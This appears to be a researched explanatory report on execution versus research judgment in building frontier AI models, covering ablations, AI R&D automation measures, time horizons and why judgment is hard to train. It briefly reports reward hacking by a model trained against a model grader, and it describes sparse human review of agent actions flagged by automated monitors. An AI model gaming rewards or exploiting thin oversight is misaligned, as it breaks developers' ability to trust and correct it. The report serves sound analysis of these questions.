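# Execution and research judgment in building frontier AI models, and whether AI is closing the gap in judgment

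## What execution and judgment mean in building a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Building one takes execution and research judgment. Execution is writing code, running training and carrying out an experiment once someone has said what to do and what counts as success. Research judgment is deciding what to attempt, which results to trust, what to do next and when to stop. The distinction has become important because laboratories now use AI systems to help develop new ones, which is called AI R&D automation. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and many researchers regard judgment as the last advantage people have over AI. Whether they are right depends on what judgment consists of, which is easiest to see in how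 a model is made.

### From small experiments to a finished model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Full-size training runs cost too much for a team to test alternatives at that scale, so the team settles most of the design beforehand using small models. It changes one ingredient, such as the mix of training texts, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the scores. Practitioners call this test an ablation. Changes that look good go into a recipe, which the team then uses to train the large model.

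Leading laboratories disclose little about their own runs, so the best records come from smaller models whose builders published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model with 32 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Pretraining, the long first stage, covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text in about 45 days. Midtraining, on a smaller selection rich in mathematics and code, took a day and a half. The team did two midtraining runs side by side and merged the results. They spent another day training the model on long documents so that it could handle long inputs.

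Post-training added nine days. The team first had the model imitate worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Evaluation ran throughout, because at each transition someone had to test the saved versions and pick one to carry forward. The whole process took 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

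In those 56 days, the team did little more than apply a recipe it had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The timetable omits that earlier research. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) shows how much computing such preparation can take, using the example of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open AI models. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. A standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half. That is roughly a thousandth of the main run's 276,480 processor-hours. Together, ablations and debugging used 161,280 hours, more than a third of the total.

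Neither of these is a frontier model, and the proportions may well differ at the top laboratories, but the method carries over to much larger models. According to Hugging Face, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion. At any size, there are far more possible tests than a team can run, so, in Hugging Face's words, "you need to know which experiments are worth running".

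### Dividing the work

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026 and written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how far the company has handed AI development over to its own models. It divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

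The division between engineering and research is similar but not identical to the division between execution and judgment. Engineering requires judgment about which infrastructure is worth building, and running an experiment is execution once a researcher has specified it. Favaro and Clark find that the large remaining gap between Claude and people is in choosing goals, "in both engineering and research".

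Their description of careers at Anthropic shows the difference between execution and judgment more clearly than the two job labels do. New employees execute a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for example what the team should build next quarter. The middle stage is hard to classify as either execution or judgment. An engineer can easily check whether the network has become faster, but nobody has said where to look first. That work takes a good deal of judgment, even though someone else chose the goal.

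A similar split appears in everyday use of AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The users came from many occupations, so the figures are weak evidence about AI laboratories in particular. They do show that execution also involves many small decisions, most of which people are willing to leave to Claude.

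David Owen of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). They described their work as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but by their accounts this took little time compared with coding and debugging, which remained a core part of the job even for senior people. Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), sorted the tasks by how easily the interviewees thought AI could take them over.

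| Part of the loop | Easier to automate | Unclear | Harder to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | | Detailed planning | High-level planning |
| Designing experiments | Prototype coding, debugging | Performance engineering | |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Organising training across many machines | |
| Analysing results | | | Interpreting results, deducing causes |

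The sample was only eight people, interviewed before AI agents could do much on their own. Still, all eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, and coding was the first work to be automated. Their answers also put interpreting results in the same column of the table as choosing the research direction, which is a broader view of judgment than the common one that it means having ideas.

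### What researchers mean by taste

Researchers often call judgment "taste", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, defined taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. In a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he added the ability to choose good ways to approach them, and contrasted taste with "technique, or execution". He illustrated technique with a chemist handling vials and pipettes. The machine-learning equivalent is skill at training models, programming and managing systems that run across many computers.

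Neel Nanda, who works in the same field, defines taste much more broadly in *My research process* (2025), as the intuition and good judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project. Researchers use it most visibly to choose a problem, but also to decide which anomaly to investigate, judge whether an experiment will separate two explanations, and identify the main claim in a mess of findings. Nanda distinguishes strategic taste, such as choosing a research problem, from tactical taste, such as designing one experiment or interpreting one plot.

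Nanda's broad sense of "research taste" is close to research judgment as a whole. The term is more useful if it covers only the part of judgment that picks promising problems and experiments before their outcomes are known. A person may be good at picking them but careless with the resulting evidence, or the reverse.

The classic discussion of choosing research problems is *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs. Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions, and part of his answer was that most of them work on problems they do not themselves believe to be important. He said a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, although any of them would bring a physicist a Nobel Prize, because nobody had a way to attack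 them. Great scientists, he observed, keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. On this account, choosing a problem well includes estimating what one could carry out.

### One experiment from idea to decision

Suppose a team's model is weak at mathematics, and its training data matches one of Hugging Face's test mixes, with 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematical text. Someone proposes doubling the share of mathematics to 20% and cutting web pages to 60%. Choosing this weakness and this remedy, out of everything the team could have worked on, is judgment. Intuition is unreliable here. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific preprints, which look like ideal training material but can make small models worse.

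The team then has to design a test, which also takes judgment. They must decide how large a model to use, how much text to train it on, which benchmarks (standard sets of questions) to use, and how big a gain would count. If the model is too small, it will answer mathematics questions more or less at random and both mixes will look alike, but a model that is too large will use up computing power that other ideas need.

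Execution begins once someone has written those choices down, and it takes a couple of days. An engineer or an AI agent samples the extra text, edits the configuration file, launches two runs that differ only in their data, restarts them if they crash, and scores both models on the benchmarks.

Suppose the new mix scores one point better on mathematics and half a point worse on common-sense questions. Ettinger and colleagues write that with models this small, such differences are "hard to distinguish from benchmark noise". The gain may be real, it may be luck, or the added text may happen to resemble the test questions. Deciding which explanation to believe takes judgment, but more execution can help. The team can repeat both runs from different random starting points. It can also use a finer measure than the share of right answers. Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte, which is the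 negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can improve even while the model still gets the question wrong. Computing it is routine, but the team must also judge whether to trust it as a forecast of what a much larger model will do.

Now the team must drop the change, adopt it or run a bigger test. If a change does harm at small scale, Hugging Face's researchers feel confident in ruling it out, but a change that helps needs checking under conditions closer to the final run. For one such check, they trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Since computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, that took nearly seven times the computation of the standard test. This is the hardest judgment in the example because a dozen other changes will probably go into the same final model,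 so the team may never find out whether it chose well.

The large run that follows is mostly execution, until something goes wrong. Hugging Face's team stopped SmolLM3 after a trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens and started again, a decision they could not have left to a test suite. Teams also have to decide whether to continue a run that is going well. After releasing their model, Ettinger and colleagues let their best reinforcement-learning run continue for another 21 days, which produced a stronger model. The team uses judgment again when it weighs the final scores and chooses its next problem.

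### Where the line blurs

Debugging is the clearest case of work that requires both execution and judgment. In the 2024 interviews, it was listed among the tasks that are easier to automate, because a fix is easy to verify. That is true when a program stops with an error message, but one of Owen's interviewees described a worse kind of bug, which gives mathematically wrong results without any error message. Another imagined asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper, hearing that it had failed, and not knowing whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. A hidden bug like this delays the work and also produces false evidence about the idea. In the data example, an error in sampling the web pages could account for the whole one-point gain. Nanda accordingly lists debugging under tactical taste, next to reading a plot.

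Judgment also depends on execution, because a researcher has to know how hard an experiment is to build before deciding whether to run it. Changing the data mix means editing a few numbers in a file, at least when the text is already available. Changing the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to earlier ones, can take much longer. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of it. An idea that takes a month to build has to look far more promising than one that takes an afternoon. This is a small-scale version of Hamming's "reasonable attack", and it is presumably why Olah insists that nobody can have taste "in a vacuum", without theoretical knowledge and hands-on familiarity with the research. Faster execution therefore also changes which experiments are worth choosing. If an agent can build the attention variant overnight, the idea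 may become worth testing, provided there is enough computing power to run the test.

### Four skills

Research judgment can be divided into four skills, and the hypothetical team needed all of them. Judging ideas means predicting, before any test, which of two proposals will turn out better, such as more mathematics or cleaner web pages. Choosing experiments means finding the test that will teach the team the most per unit of computing power. Interpreting results means deciding whether to believe the one-point gain, what caused it and whether the evidence is sufficient to act on. Setting direction means choosing what to improve, which the team did first when it chose mathematics.

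Taste, in the narrow sense, is part of all these skills except interpretation, which starts once the outcome is known. The skills also differ in how quickly a person learns from mistakes, which is one reason judgment is hard to train. Nanda estimates that feedback on a single experiment or plot often arrives within minutes to days, while feedback on the choice of a research problem can take months or years.

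## How much of the execution AI now does

Most of what outsiders know about how much of the execution AI does comes from the companies that build AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Each company also chooses what to count, so how a figure is defined matters as much as how large it is.

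### Claude's share of the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts lines merged into production software and credits Claude only with those it can trace to it. The figure is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and conventional tools automatically generated some of the others. The company's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

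The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure also means that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it, since their 2024 output equals only an eighth of what they merge today.

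The value of the increase therefore depends on what the extra code does. Some of it does work that people had put off indefinitely. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to that job for four years, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic develops models. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

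To find out whether the code works, Anthropic had another Claude model judge Claude Code sessions. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two or three days.

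Anthropic would normally give such a problem to an engineer with some experience. The 76% may be too high, though, because a judge that reads only the session may miss a bug that appears weeks later. Staff also choose which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. Those changes probably don't explain a rise of 50 points, so the trend is more informative than the exact level.

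### A test that stays the same

Anthropic avoids the problem of changing workloads in one of its measurements by repeating the same exercise with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

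How much anyone can speed up a program depends on how inefficient it was to begin with. Code that specialists have already tuned for a frontier model has much less room for improvement, so the 52-fold speedup does not mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. The comparisons with earlier models and with people are more informative, because the models and the people all started from the same code. But the human result reflects a time limit, and a researcher with several weeks might get well beyond a 4-fold speedup.

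The exercise is almost entirely execution, because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and a wrong guess only means doing another run. Claude is now far better than people at this kind of work. Claude agents have also carried out an entire safety research project, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Writing code is only part of building a model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to cover all of the work, along with measures of how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic said it wanted to let the public see how far AI is building its own next version.

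IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. For example, restarting crashed jobs might be a category under running experiments. Claude then researched how staff do the work in each category and what part AI plays in it. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned an automation level.

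The levels come from a scale that Epoch AI proposed. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. In the stages between, AI assists, collaborates and leads. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

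A rating by the company's own model is reasonably good evidence of where AI takes part, because agents leave logs and code changes behind. It can also show a trend, as long as the rater and its instructions stay the same. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could be real even if individual ratings contain a good deal of error.

The 26% figure is less reliable. Whether Claude led a task or collaborated on it depends on who made the decisions, and that can be missing from written records. If an engineer rejects several approaches over lunch and then types a one-line instruction, Claude will appear in the records to have done nearly everything. Work that consists mostly of thinking and talking may not enter the sample at all, so the index probably measures execution better than judgment. A second Claude assigns the levels so that the first doesn't grade its own work, but the two are likely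 to miss the same things.

The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides the work. If it splits debugging into ten categories and research planning into two, debugging may count for more than its importance warrants. An automation level doesn't measure the quality of the work, or how much the rest of the work depends on the part humans still do.

Outsiders could settle some of this. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor measures such as these. It would be useful to have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without knowing Claude's ratings, and to interview the engineers who did the tasks.

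The description of AL4 as "people only supervise" also overstates how much people see. According to IT之家, Claude agents made more than a billion decisions at Anthropic in August 2026. Automated monitors look for dangerous actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of those go to a person. Staff also look at results during their own work, but they cannot follow most of what the agents do.

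### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures execution from outside the companies. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

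p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k is the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k must equal one quarter, so with k = 1 the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours. The clock measures the human's time, and the model fails on half the tasks of that length.

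METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. METR (2026) enlarged its task set by 34% in January, partly to get tighter estimates for those models. Within months, Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the set's upper limit. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. They remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

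The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and others had none, so METR had to estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR may have been underestimating the models. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

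### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern-level goal.

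OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, even some that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. The definition covers only execution. A human intern at this level would also be expected to develop opinions about what to try next, but at OpenAI people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The definition also doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed, so a system could meet it by completing some tasks that take days while failing at many others.

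OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Udinmwen (2026) reports the main ones in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.

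The unevenness fits what Owen's interviewees expected in 2024. They were less sure about automating performance engineering, which is much of what makes inference code hard, than about automating the monitoring of training runs. So AI has not finished taking over execution, and some of the remaining human advantage lies in difficult engineering and has little to do with research taste.

### Benchmarks and real work

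A model that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of roughly that length, or a little less. METR's best figure is about ten times longer. That gap is too large to ignore, even though the two figures are not strictly comparable because they involve different models and different ways of judging success.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. Naam compares time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, for the same models at 80% success. He finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI reports for its own research and 41 times longer than Google's.

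These ratios depend on long horizons that Naam inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. Naam also considers the objections that this index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and that real work includes some impossible tasks. The last objection matters a good deal at an 80% success rate. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, even an excellent model can fail only one other task in ten and still reach 80%.

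Another of Naam's comparisons puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at around 12 minutes. If that is right, agents there succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and nearly half the time on tasks more than ten times as long. On METR's curve, this means a low k, where success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Many of the failures must then have causes other than length, such as missing context, unclear instructions or unfamiliar code. Longer time horizons on well-specified tasks would not automatically prevent those failures.

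Epoch AI's own experience supports this. It tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to an entry dated 17 November 2026 in its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI researches and writes about AI rather than training models, so the result is only indirect evidence about the laboratories. But the six models included the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

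*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies track automation in their actual work, partly because benchmarks differ from practice. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing good models once those models can complete nearly all the tasks. According to Anthropic, AI went from about 20% success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether it can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, in 2024 to nearly solving the benchmark fifteen months later.

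### How much more people get done

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

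People can easily misjudge how much AI has raised their output. Suppose a researcher used to spend 60% of the week on coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The old week's work now takes 46% of a week, so output has gone up 2.2 times, but a researcher who remembers mainly the coding could honestly give a much higher number. "Four times the output" is also ambiguous. It might mean that doing one's present tasks without AI would take four times as long, though some of those tasks are worth doing only because AI has made them quick. It might also mean that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which is a much stronger claim.

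METR had already criticised an earlier survey, used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, as providing little evidence about the level of risk. It found the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed, and its previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low at the time. The March survey had far more respondents, but a larger sample does not help if most people err in the same direction.

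People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. When METR tested early-2025 AI tools with experienced software developers, the tools made them 19% slower, although the developers believed they had worked faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still find it hard to judge their own speed.

Other estimates from the first half of 2026 were much lower than the survey's. In a podcast interview in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. After Anthropic released the fourfold figure, several outside commentators guessed that Mythos Preview made employees about 1.5 times faster at everything, based on little more than informal conversations and their own use of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, expected overall progress to speed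 up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei and Greenblatt estimated the pace of progress as a whole, which can rise much less than any one person's output, so a fourfold gain for individuals would not prove them wrong. But their numbers look too low for late 2026, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

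## Why judgment is thought harder to automate, and the case that it can be learned

AI does best at the parts of model building where someone has already set the goal and a program can score the result. Labs can also train models most easily on this kind of work. Most arguments that judgment will lag start from this fact about training, and the usual reply is that it matters less than it seems to.

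### Training on tasks a program can check

A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check, for example by running tests. Models learn such tasks through reinforcement learning, which is organised trial and error. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure used for this training, describes the steps for a coding task.

The model receives a description of a software problem, a copy of the code, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where it can run commands without harming anything else. It edits files and tries things out over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts its changes, applies them in a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. The results determine a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour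 more likely, and the cycle repeats.

The model tries each task several times, because a reward is informative only in comparison with other attempts. A common method, group relative policy optimization, gives each attempt the score

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58, and the update pushes the model towards the former and away from the latter. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the task. Good training tasks are therefore ones that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

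Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug, so it can discover methods its trainers don't know, but it needs a huge number of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese laboratory's report on teaching models to reason, says that each training step for one of its models used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 graded attempts. Coding attempts take longer but are still quick. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a run that stopped attempts after 30 minutes, allowed two more minutes for the check and kept up to 280 attempts going at once. The run reached its 48th training step in about 46 hours. Even if every attempt had taken the full 32 minutes, there would have been time for about 24,000.

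Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, argues in *Verifiability* that AI has progressed unevenly because some tasks suit this process better than others. He says a model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. For other tasks, developers must rely on imitation of human examples or hope that skills learned elsewhere generalise. Laboratories have invested in tasks that models can practise. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for reinforcement learning.

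### Why a research direction makes a poor training task

To train an AI to make choices like the earlier team's decision to improve its model's mathematics, someone would have to score those choices, and it is not obvious how. The model may well have become better at mathematics, but the team might have gained more by working on something else, and nobody tried the alternative. There is no test for whether a bug was the right one to spend three months on, as there is for whether it has been fixed.

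Developers can ask experts for a verdict instead, but experts disagree. Anthropic had to use human judgment as the standard for its benchmark of AI safety research proposals because many safety questions have no automatic check. People often differed about which proposal was better. A model trained on one researcher's verdicts may learn that researcher's preferences and little about which research will succeed.

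Even with an agreed score, the feedback would arrive slowly. A reader of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research's blog asked whether training an AI to do a month's work requires an environment that lasts a month, and guessed that the cost would be astronomical. Some arithmetic supports the guess. A month-long research project that kept eight H100 processors busy would cost nearly $12,000 at $2 per processor-hour. By comparison, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that 64 attempts at a long task would soon cost $480, or $7.50 each.

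| | Coding task | Month-long research project |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a score | At most 32 minutes | A month |
| Time for 24,000 attempts, 280 at once | 46 hours | About 7 years |
| Computing cost per attempt | About $7.50 | About $12,000 |
| Computing cost of a training step with 512 attempts | About $3,800 | About $6 million |

These figures are rough, and a rich laboratory might pay $6 million for a training step if it taught the model enough, but it could not wait seven years for a run that would take two days if the task were coding. Faster thinking doesn't help much either, because a model that can write a week's worth of code in an hour still cannot make someone else's training run finish sooner. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluating one candidate idea can take days of processor time, while research agents propose far more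 candidates than they have the compute to run.

Some bets take much longer than a month to resolve. Drago's *The Future of Taste*, an essay from the time of GPT-4.5, uses the example of founding a company. A model would have to propose an idea, build the business and wait to see whether it survived, just to get one data point. In mathematics, it can take a century to judge a new concept. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, discussed this problem with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson.

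A single score at the end of a long project is also hard to learn from. If the project fails, the score doesn't show which of several hundred decisions was wrong. One remedy is to score the intermediate steps, which DeepSeek tried for reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company gave up because it could not easily define a step or tell whether a step was correct. Using another model as the grader led to reward hacking, in which the trained model scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. Steps in a research project are even less well defined than steps in a mathematical argument.

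Imitation, Karpathy's other route, needs good examples, and the public record of research is a poor source of them. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* cites Richard Feynman's complaint, in his 1965 Nobel lecture, that polished papers hide the blind alleys. A model trained only on papers gets the experiment that worked, but not the earlier attempts or the reasons the team abandoned them. It can learn what successful research looks like afterwards, which is different from learning to pick it beforehand. DeepSeek's report is unusual in describing failed attempts, but readers cannot tell whether they came before or after the breakthrough. A model would need that information to learn when to give up on a method.

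Amy Tam, an investor at Bloomberg Beta, made missing data a central part of an essay on why research taste resists automation. According to zby's (2026) summary in *Ingest*, Tam argues that neither the successes nor the failures behind good taste are public. zby fairly criticizes Tam for expecting the gap to close without specifying what evidence would show that it had, so almost any result would fit the thesis. Tam's co-authors also come from a company that appears to sell research tools, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion.

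Some of what researchers know never becomes data because they can't put it into words. An experienced researcher may glance at a training curve, sense that something is wrong and stop the run. The log records that the run stopped but not what the researcher noticed. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, draws on Nanda's distinction between the quick intuition that an anomaly is important and the slower reasoning that explains why. A written explanation captures the reasoning much better than the intuition. People usually acquire the intuition by doing research, often beside someone who already has it.

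Finally, a good choice depends on facts outside the problem. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of searching for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. An AI system can generate candidate materials, but a battery scientist must first judge whether the material is what holds batteries back and whether any laboratory has the equipment to test the candidates. In an AI company, such facts include what customers need, what rivals are about to release and how many processors will be free. A training environment small enough to run thousands of times leaves out most of these facts.

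The context also can't be reset. As Iyer puts it, a model cannot reinvent the "tech tree", the order in which one discovery makes the next possible, inside a training environment. A developer could ask a model which research direction looked best in 2016, but a model that has read the later literature already knows what happened, so it could earn the reward from memory without learning foresight.

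Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. More money can buy more experiments, and better record-keeping can preserve information about failures, but neither will make people agree on what a research programme was worth.

A 2024 preprint by Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, deserves no weight as evidence. It appeared to show that AI makes the judgment of top scientists more valuable, and some people still cite it as empirical support, including a reader commenting under Drago's essay. MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that after an internal review it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and it asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

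### The case that judgment can be learned

People who expect AI to acquire judgment accept that it can't practise on thousands of month-long projects, but argue that it may not need to, because many research decisions can be scored much sooner. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Each took about 65 H100-hours, and most used models with fewer than 200 million parameters. At $2 per H100-hour, 24,000 experiments of that size would cost about $3 million, little more than the cost of the single run that produced Olmo 3. A frontier laboratory could easily afford to let a model practise choosing among them.

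AI research may even be an unusually good subject for such practice. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that it offers many measurable stand-ins for general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Historians have no comparable measures to help them choose what to study.

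Cindy Wu had objected that someone must define a metric before models can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. Patel replied that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems, then became useful much more widely.

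That history is good evidence that a narrow score can lead to general advances. But people chose those scores and noticed which results were worth applying elsewhere, so a weaker form of Wu's point still holds. Small tests can also mislead. When Claude agents did their safety research project, they far outscored human researchers on the measure they were given, but Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A model that practises only on small experiments may become very good at finding methods that work only at that scale.

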